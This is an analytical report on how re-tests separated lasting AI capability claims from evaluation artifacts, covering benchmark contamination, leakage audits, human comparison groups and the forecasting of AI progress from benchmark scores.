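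The large gains that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made on MATH-500 with random and wrong rewards are not evidence of new mathematical ability. Results from OLMo-2 show that such gains do not require leaked answers, but its average improvements were modest, and they were very small before it began training on more task-focused data. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions gives little support to the claim of cross-domain generality in either model family. It did raise Qwen's science score by more than 13 points in both studies, which was slightly less than the gain from reinforcement learning in one study and far more in the other.

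## Which evaluation practices separated lasting claims from artifacts

The table lists the eight claims, the re-tests that did most to settle them, and the practice on which each verdict depended.

| Claim | Decisive re-test | Practice that decided it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen GPT-2 matches fully trained networks on images and arithmetic | Rothermel and colleagues | Equal tuning of the baseline | Artifact |
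| CLIP recognises objects in unfamiliar styles | Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Retraining without drawings and paintings | Mostly an artifact |
| One agent can do many tasks and learns new ones more easily | Held-out tasks in the Gato paper; altered versions of LIBERO for later robot models | Held-out tasks and counterfactual variants | Held up for trained tasks, in part for new ones |
| Abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow | Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo; Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Rescoring the same answers; equal practice for every model | Held up in part |
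| GPT-3 has a very general capacity for analogy | Hodel and West; Lewis and Mitchell | Counterfactual variants | Held up in part |
| High GSM8K scores show an ability to solve new problems | Zhang and colleagues | New matched test items | Held up for the leading models of 2024, in part for Phi and Mistral |
| Models understand pictures as well as experts do | Asadi and colleagues | Input removal | Held up in part |
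| Reinforcement learning on mathematics improves reasoning elsewhere | Shao and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | Random rewards as a control; the same training for two models | Held up in part |

Only two of these headline claims were artifacts, and researchers discovered both by training models again. Tests of finished models mostly narrowed a claim. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because both faults were in the training settings or the training data, which a new test of a finished model doesn't change.

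### What each practice caught and missed

The best evidence about claims of novelty comes from retraining a model without a whole kind of data. Doing this with CLIP exposed what an earlier re-test had missed. The earlier re-test had deleted the training images most similar to the test images, which left many other drawings and paintings in place. Retraining also forces researchers to define the domain. In several standard test sets that were supposed to contain only photographs or only drawings, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 5% of the images were of the other kind. The main weakness of retraining is the compute it requires, which has so far confined the method to small models.

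Equal tuning ranks next. It produced the most complete reversal of the eight cases and requires no access to training data. It also changed a side result from the original GPT-2 experiments, which had suggested that fully trained networks did worse as they grew. Rothermel and colleagues found that, with suitable learning rates, the pretrained ones did better with size on every task they tried. Giving all models the same preparatory training before a test applies the same idea to data, and it removed most of the apparent jump on MMLU. But equal tuning only helps with comparisons between models or methods, and can't show whether a task was new to a model.

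New test items matched to the old ones can reveal test leakage even in closed models, or clear a model of suspicion, as GSM1k did for the leading models of 2024. They rank lower because they don't detect domain contamination or training on the test task, and because each set stops being hidden once its owner publishes it.

Counterfactual variants require fewer resources and revealed some of the plainest failures, such as robot models that reached for a bottle after the testers had removed it. They also caused the most disputes, because critics who changed an alphabet or a set of numbers often made the task harder too. The altered pictures in the image-question case avoided this problem because they were easier than the originals.

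Removing the input takes almost no effort, but it tests the benchmark more than the model. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone doesn't show whether a model used the image it received, so researchers have to compare answers with and without the image. The model's written reasoning doesn't help. Asadi and colleagues found that descriptions of missing images read just like descriptions of real ones. They also found that merely naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy, which suggests that the models had learned the patterns of particular datasets.

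Searches for overlap between training and test data were the least useful of these practices. They can reveal leaked test items, but finding none proves little. OpenAI's search for copies of test images in CLIP's training data was probably accurate, but it was not designed to find drawings that weren't copies, and those mattered much more.

### Why word matching misses paraphrases

Developers usually clean training data by looking for long runs of text that also occur in a test. OpenAI looked for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 and a shared string of 50 characters for GPT-4.

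A filter that searches for shared runs of 13 words would catch a verbatim copy of the 13-word question "What is the last train from Harwick that arrives in Dunmore before noon?" If someone replaces "Harwick" with another town, the longest shared run falls to six words. It falls to two if a traveller writes, "I have to be in Dunmore by midday, so which Harwick departure is the latest I can catch?", although anyone who can answer one question can answer the other. Searching for shorter runs would not solve the problem, because phrases such as "is the last" appear on many unrelated pages.

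Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many equivalents such filters miss:

1. They took all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text, and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, they retrieved the passages with the most similar lists.
3. A language model judged whether each pair was equivalent, since similar passages often are not. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were equivalent or identical.
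4. They ran standard filters on the confirmed pairs.

Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one equivalent in the training data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These percentages probably understate how well the filters work, because Olmo's makers had already cleaned the data, leaving the kind of pairs that filters tend to miss.

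The CodeForces figure also depends on a very accurate judge. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had labelled as different. With 100 candidates per problem, a 5.5% error rate would produce at least one false match for more than 99% of problems (1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰). The researchers therefore had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs. The MBPP figure is more reliable because about 40% of the closest candidates were true equivalents.

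### How much leaked items raise a score

Finding equivalents of benchmark problems in the training data doesn't show that they raised a score, so Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on such equivalents. They used MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories, because they had found no equivalents of it in the Olmo 3 data. They wrote four new versions of each problem in one half of the benchmark and included these 500 rewrites in 10,000 training examples. On the other half, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than the same models trained without the rewrites.

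The researchers estimated a rate of four versions of each problem per 10,000 training examples for MBPP. But they rewrote 125 MuSR problems at once, so one training example in 20 was a MuSR problem. Much of the gain may therefore come from training on the test task. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also arose because the score of the model trained without rewrites fell from 57.4% to 51.0% over the second half of training.

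The effect varied between benchmarks. In separate experiments, rewrites barely helped on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. But training on equivalents of MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so in that case the model had learned something more general.

The effect of exact copies of test problems in training data has been easier to isolate. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million weights on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models trained without any. At about 100 copies, which would be roughly 2% of the largest model's training text,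 scores jumped. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero, however many copies the model had trained on.

The gains therefore came from memorisation. Models this small can hardly solve competition problems, so they could have scored well only by memorising the leaked solutions. A larger model might instead learn a method from them.

Loss on the test problems was a much more sensitive sign of contamination than the score. A single copy of the problems in the training data usually pushed the loss below the lowest level a clean model could reach with any amount of computing, according to the researchers' fitted curve. A check based on how predictable the problems are to a model can therefore detect a leak that has not changed the score. This may explain why, in the school-arithmetic case, the test problems were predictable to Llemma but it scored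 almost as well on new ones.

Random sampling also disrupted the recall of memorised solutions. At a temperature of 0, a model always writes the most probable next token. At a temperature of 1, it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If each token of a memorised solution has a probability of 0.99, a model at temperature 1 reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In the experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by about half for lightly contaminated models and by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. Testers could use this as an easy check for memorisation, though the experiment doesn't show whether it works on models that can also solve the problems without recalling them.

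### The benchleaking audit

Another way to find leaks is to let a model keep writing after it has answered a question. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tried this on 20 benchmarks with four base models, which have been pretrained but not trained as assistants. They gave the model a few solved examples and one test question, turned off the rules that normally end an answer, and compared the extra text with the rest of the benchmark. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the reference answer exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

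Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in order, with their reference solutions and a misspelling from the original. None of this text was in the prompt. Over the whole test, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval problems and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 6.7%.

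Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average score, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3.

The adjusted score understates what ERNIE can do, because it gives no credit for leaked items that the model could have solved anyway. On GSM8K, 80.1% of the items had leaked, so even a perfect model with the same leaks could score no more than 19.9%. ERNIE scored 17.2%. A fairer estimate looks only at the items not flagged as leaked:

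accuracy on the other items = adjusted score / (1 − share leaked) = 17.2 / 0.199 ≈ 86%.

The table applies this formula to three benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Items leaked | ERNIE's original score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on the other items | Original scores of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 | 72 to 85 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 | 88 to 96 |
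| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 34.6 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50 | 48 to 51 |

With the leaked items removed, ERNIE still did at least as well as its rivals on GSM8K and OpenBookQA. On GPQA, it got about 76% of the leaked questions right but only 50% of the others, so its lead there probably came from the leak. Some of the remaining items may also have leaked, since the test catches only those that a model happens to write out. However, under a looser rule that counted an item as leaked if just the question matched, ERNIE's accuracy on the remaining items was almost the same, at 88% on GSM8K and 52% on GPQA.

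The continuation test can also give false alarms. WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous sentences, consists of pairs that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having trained on it. The continuation test flagged 13% to 14% of WinoGrande as leaked for all four models. Qin and colleagues warn against treating these matches as evidence of leakage, but their adjusted scores still count the items as wrong, which accounts for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek lost.

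The researchers also repeated an earlier audit of the agent Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks with hidden grading rules. One task asks for a four-part harmony and doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges from the hidden test. Choral ranges are fairly standard, so a good guess could explain this example. But apparent hidden rules also appeared in the model's output while it worked on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with only one task for its predecessor. These counts are rough because they rely on a language model's judgments of one attempt at each task.

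### The choice of human comparison group

Some claims of human-level ability depend on which people a study chooses for comparison, though none of the eight verdicts did. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, and that this was in the top 10% of test takers. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of about 297. A score of 270 is enough to pass in the vast majority of the states that use the exam.

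In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found no documented source for the percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4, but the figure roughly matched a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-time ones. The table shows GPT-4's estimated percentile in different groups.

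| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The exam's administrators don't publish percentiles, so Martínez estimated the last two rows by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. If F(s) is the share of first-time candidates who score below s, and c is the pass mark, then the percentile among those who passed is

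(F(s) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c)).

About 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, so GPT-4 is at about the 45th percentile among those who score 270 or higher ((0.62 − 0.31) / 0.69 ≈ 0.45). The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which is its estimate for a score of 300.

The multiple-choice result held up when Martínez ran that part 50 times, averaging 75.6% correct compared with 75.7% in the original study. The essay score is less certain, because the original graders had no official rubric and compared GPT-4's essays with good answers from real candidates. But GPT-4 earned 158 points on the multiple-choice part, so it needed only 112 on the essays to reach 270, a score that about 96% of first-time candidates beat. The claim that GPT-4 could pass looks secure, unlike the claim that it was in the top 10%. The original researchers reject Martínez's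 conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

Prompt wording mattered about as much as the comparison group. GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with a bare instruction and 79.5% with a tailored prompt that included worked examples. Among July candidates, those scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles.

Recent results from other countries raise the same issue. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small open model that scored 120 on the 2025 Japanese bar exam by voting over four attempts, above the averages for all human candidates (102.1) and for successful ones (110.6). *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found that five models reached the threshold for Taiwan's bar exam but none reached the one for judges and prosecutors, although the two exams share their questions. On Thai bar essays, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026)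 found that two of eight models passed, compared with 15 of 42 students. The study notes that one could describe the models either as equal to the median student or as worse than human candidates.

### How re-tests go wrong

The most common fault in the re-tests was that the original and altered problems differed in difficulty, as when the altered school-arithmetic problems had larger numbers or ambiguous clauses. Critics can check for this by giving both versions to people, or to models that can't have memorised either one. A variant can also require a skill unrelated to the claim, as the shuffled alphabets did when GPT-4 had to count positions.

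Bad labels and faulty scoring can make good models look weak, as ImageNet's wrong labels did for GPT-4o. A fault in a shared scoring program is worse because it can affect many studies. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found that EleutherAI's widely used LM Evaluation Harness gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. They helped correct the fault and warn that some MATH scores computed with the program before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. Testers can easily catch this kind of fault by submitting the reference solutions as if a model had written them.

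Finally, a sound re-test can mislead people who apply its results to newer models. Writing new items and publishing the study takes months, and developers have often released a better model by then. The first analogy re-tests, for example, are poor evidence about GPT-5.4.

### What a paper should report

Which practices are most useful depends on whether a paper claims breadth, novelty or transfer. Several require only another test run, so a small team can carry them out. Where costs are known, the figures below come from the studies in this report.

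| Claim | What to report | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | How the team chose the tasks, and the score and uncertainty for each one | Little beyond the existing test runs |
| Breadth | The score without an input that the task supposedly requires, such as the image | One more test run |
| Breadth, compared with people | Who the people were, and the model's percentile in more than one group | A few hours if score distributions exist, otherwise a new study with participants |
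| Novelty | The number of paraphrased test items in the training data | Two days on eight H100 processors to convert 260 GB of text, plus the judging |
| Novelty | The score on new items matched for difficulty | About $150 per problem for GSM1k |
| Novelty | The score on a second benchmark from the same field | One more test run |
| Novelty | The score of a smaller model trained without the domain | Several days on four or eight A100 processors for each small CLIP model |
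| Transfer | The score of a second model that differs only in the training under study | One more training run, at a smaller scale if necessary |
| Transfer | The results after equal tuning of both models, with several random seeds | 15 training runs per model for five learning rates and three seeds |

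## What the re-tests imply for forecasting AI capabilities

Many forecasts of AI progress start from benchmark scores, so errors in the scores can carry over into the forecasts. An inflated score overstates what a model can do today, but not necessarily how fast models are improving. Since late 2024, however, most forecasters have underestimated progress.

### Three ways to extend a trend

The simplest way to forecast a capability is to plot the best score on one test against time and extend the line. This works poorly at both ends of the scale. Before any model can do the task, the line is flat at zero, which is how the dispute about sudden abilities arose. Once models approach 100%, the test can't measure further progress. The forecast can also depend on very few test items. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, for 2025, a much-quoted trend in software ability rested on just 14 tasks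 that take people one to four hours.

A second method merges many tests into an index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the formula behind it:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all three quantities at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the researchers can compare an old model tested only on easy benchmarks with a new one tested only on hard benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5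 has 150.

The third method looks for a few underlying abilities that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. Three abilities accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third was mostly programming. The forecast then takes two steps:

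S_m ≈ θ_f · log(compute) + ν_f

log(E_m / (1 − E_m)) ≈ β · S_m + α

S_m is the model's set of abilities, and E_m is its error rate on a harder task. The constants θ_f and ν_f belong to one family of models, such as Llama 2, while β and α are the same for all families. With this method, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was already public, so this was a retrospective test of the formula rather than a true forecast.

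### When inflation changes the slope

Suppose, using invented figures, that the best model's true accuracy on the railway-timetable benchmark rises by 10 percentage points a year. Leaked questions might add 8 points to each year's score, or they might add 2 points in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 10 in 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Gain per year | Straight-line forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
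| True accuracy, % | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Reported, constant inflation | 48 | 58 | 68 | 10 | 88 |
| Reported, growing inflation | 42 | 56 | 70 | 14 | 98 |

If benchmark scores are inflated by a constant 8 points, the forecast trend has the correct slope but is 8 points too high in every year, and a forecaster would expect models to reach 80% about ten months before they do. If the inflation grows over time, the slope is also too steep, so the error increases the further ahead one forecasts.

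But inflation that is constant in percentage points varies once a forecaster converts scores to an index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. By the formula above, 8 extra percentage points add about 4 ECI points on WeirdML and 1.5 on ARC-AGI when they raise a score from 50% to 58%, but about 21 and 8 when they raise it from 90% to 98%. A steady leak on a nearly saturated test can therefore look like an acceleration. In practice the index dampens this effect, because it combines at least four benchmarks for each model and gives less weight to scores near the ceiling.

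The formula also cancels any inflation that is equal for all models on its scale. If a leak helps every model equally on a benchmark, the benchmark appears easier, but the differences between models stay the same. Inflation that differs between models distorts the comparison. Epoch AI acknowledges some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to proprietary ones than they are.

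Differences in test-task training between old and new models are a particular problem for forecasters because they change the trend. On MMLU, newer base models seemed to get more out of the same amount of compute, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared once every model had been trained on the test task. That casts some doubt on estimates of how fast training methods are improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although their results range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Their capability index uses only scores, with no correction for test-task training, so part of the sixfold gain may come from that training.

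Ruan and colleagues' method has a related weakness. If developers add exam-style questions to their training data, scores on several exam-style benchmarks rise together, and the analysis counts the shared rise as an ability. One base model from 2026 could recite most of the items in GSM8K and HumanEval, two of the eight benchmarks they used. Ruan and colleagues caution that this kind of analysis depends heavily on which models and benchmarks it includes.

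A narrow choice of subjects can bias the slope even if nothing has leaked. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where reinforcement learning with a checker works best. Some of the faster pace may therefore reflect the choice of benchmarks. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software can't show whether this is so, because Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

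### Whether ability in one field predicts ability in another

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, though not always. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a software benchmark than their general score predicted, and lower on one that tests recognising places in photographs. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent models still have the software advantage, while the mathematics gap may be narrowing.

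Larger models trained on more data tend to improve in every subject at once, and that alone would produce a strong correlation between scores in different subjects. If a developer put all its effort into one subject, scores in the others might stop rising with it. A forecaster who predicts medical ability from mathematics scores therefore assumes that developers will keep training on a similar mixture of data.

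Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict results on unfamiliar tasks from what each question demands. They point out that DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics contest says little about its chances on any one problem, easy or hard. Their method has four steps:

1. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and understanding other minds. Each runs from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more.
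2. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 test questions, drawn from 63 tasks.
3. They tested 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale from how its success changed with the demand.
4. They trained a simple predictor to estimate, from a question's ratings, whether a given model would answer it correctly.

In one illustration, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for that. The predictor did better than two less transparent methods, one using numerical representations of the text and the other a fine-tuned language model. Its advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks.

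This is good evidence that some information about ability carries over between tasks, if one first breaks the tasks into their demands. One of the scales rates how unusual a question is, which should help to separate ability from memory, but it doesn't replace searching the training data. The method predicts how an existing model will do on a new question, so to use it on next year's model, a forecaster would first have to predict that model's abilities.

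The widest comparison of trends between fields is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It uses nine existing benchmarks to estimate models' 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional needs, that it completes half the time. In software, science questions and contest mathematics, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. In computer use, where a model operates a screen or web page as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

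A forecaster who knew only the software horizon would therefore have been wrong about the length of the computer-use horizon by a factor of about 50, but roughly right about its growth rate. At one doubling every four months, closing a 50-fold gap takes about 5.6 doublings, or 23 months. The forecaster would also have been wrong about the growth rate for driving. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold.

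METR calls these estimates noisy. Several of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and where a benchmark had only an overall score, the researchers had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They gave up on the measure for video questions because longer videos were hardly more difficult. They also suspect that people build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave out fields where progress is slow.

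The computer-use gap then narrowed quickly. According to Epoch AI's scoring of a survey of forecasts for 2025, the best score on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, rose from 24.5% when the survey began to 72.6%, close to the human score of about 73%. Low scores in the middle of 2025 were therefore a poor guide to how well models would do even by the end of that year.

The main update in 2026 concerns software. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For other fields, it still refers readers to the 2025 comparison. It also shows that even within software, a model's horizon is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed at a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always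 succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have underestimated language models before. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

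| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
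| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like those with a Millennium Prize | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were more optimistic than most but still far too low. He gives two main reasons. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace of the previous months would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he thought in percentage points, although early in a benchmark's life a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

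The second mistake can produce a large error, as it does on FrontierMath, where the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% over the period of the 2025 survey. Adding the same number of percentage points again gives 79%, while repeating the rise on the logistic scale gives 96%, which is close to what happened. The logistic forecast is sensitive to the starting point, though. Epoch notes that OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey, and starting from there, the same method predicts only 60%.

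Inflated scores can't explain most of these missed forecasts. Training on leaked questions may raise a model's FrontierMath score, but it can't give the model a proof of an unsolved theorem or increase the developer's revenue. Revenue is still an imperfect measure of ability, since it also depends on prices and marketing.

Assuming the old pace would continue also produced a larger error than most re-tests found in scores. OpenAI's o1-mini had an ECI of about 137 in September 2024. At 6 points a year, the best model of June 2026 would have reached 147, but Claude Fable 5 reached 162, about 15 points more. By comparison, the largest drop on GSM1k was 8 percentage points, which is equivalent to 1.5 to 4 ECI points near the middle of the two benchmarks described earlier. The forecasting error was smaller over a shorter period. A line that Ho and colleagues fitted to the best models up to September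 2024 and extended by a year was only slightly too low.

Not every group of forecasters underestimated AI progress. In the survey that Epoch scored, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The median forecast for Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, was 20 points too low. According to Todd, forecasters were also broadly right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Predicting a test score accurately is therefore not enough to predict how the ability will affect the economy.

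### How quickly negative findings expire

Hodel and West reported in 2023 that GPT-3 failed on the shuffled alphabet. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, later passed the same test. Unless contamination explains GPT-5.4's score, the finding stayed true of the best models for at most about two and a half years. It may have stopped being true well before then, but the gap between tests is too long to tell when.

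Other negative findings became outdated even faster. Many robot models failed on the altered LIBERO tasks in 2025, but by 2026 newer models succeeded on most of them. Small models struggled with longer school-arithmetic problems, but o1-preview handled them in the same paper, so the finding was already out of date for the best models when it was published.

These examples are too few for a reliable average, and some weaknesses last longer. For instance, the best models of late 2026 still count objects in pictures badly. But the general pace of improvement is a rough guide. The frontier rises 14 ECI points a year, which is the gap between GPT-4o (129) and o1 (143), and few people would judge o1 by a test of GPT-4o. A year-old result describes models about that far behind the current frontier.

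Findings about a test or the cause of a score stay true much longer than findings about what models can't do. The X-ray benchmark that a text-only model passed will not become a better test of vision when models improve. Better models also won't change the fact that CLIP's accuracy on drawings came mostly from drawings in its training data. A forecaster should therefore give less weight to a claim that models can't do a task as it ages, but should not discount a finding about what a score measures because it is old.

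### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, benchmarks give a misleading picture of how fast AI is improving at much of the work people do, because nearly all benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can score.

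METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it, and that they did worse on messier tasks. A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning works most easily where answers can be checked with little effort. METR also notes that its benchmarks leave out most of the skills required in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

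It is less clear that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks will last. It can grow even while performance on both improves. If success on checkable tasks rises from 30% to 90% and on open-ended tasks from 20% to 50%, the gap grows from 10 points to 40. After that, success on checkable tasks can rise by at most 10 points, so the gap will eventually shrink if success on open-ended tasks keeps rising.

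A task can also move from one kind to the other. Finding a new proof used to look like open-ended work. Todd expected models to be much better at hard problems with known answers than at problems that need a new insight, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Lean has since made many proofs checkable by machine, and models have solved hundreds of open problems. Developers may find ways to check work in other fields too, although it can take years to find out whether a management decision was good. Progress in computer use is weaker evidence, because a program can check whether a model completed an OSWorld task.

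The gap is therefore a good reason to expect today's models to do worse on open-ended work than their benchmark scores suggest, but not to predict that they will still be weak at it in three years.

### Rules for a forecaster

1. Convert percentages to a logistic scale before extending a trend, and try more than one starting point. For FrontierMath, the choice between two defensible starting scores changed the forecast for the end of 2026 from 96% to 60%.
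2. Lower today's score if a matched re-test found inflation, but lower the slope only if newer models are more inflated than older ones. On MMLU, the newer models owed nearly all of their lead to practice with the test task.
3. Give weight to both the recent pace and the older one. Todd's compromise between them was too low, but Ho and colleagues' method for spotting accelerations raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations that contained none.
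4. Forecast each field from its own results. METR found similar growth in software and computer use but much slower growth in self-driving, and no software score would have revealed the difference.
5. After a year, repeat any test that models failed, using the best current model and new items, since published ones such as the shuffled alphabet may have leaked.
6. Compare the forecast with something that developers can't train on, such as revenue or the number of open problems solved. In 2026, both showed that progress was faster than most forecasters had expected.
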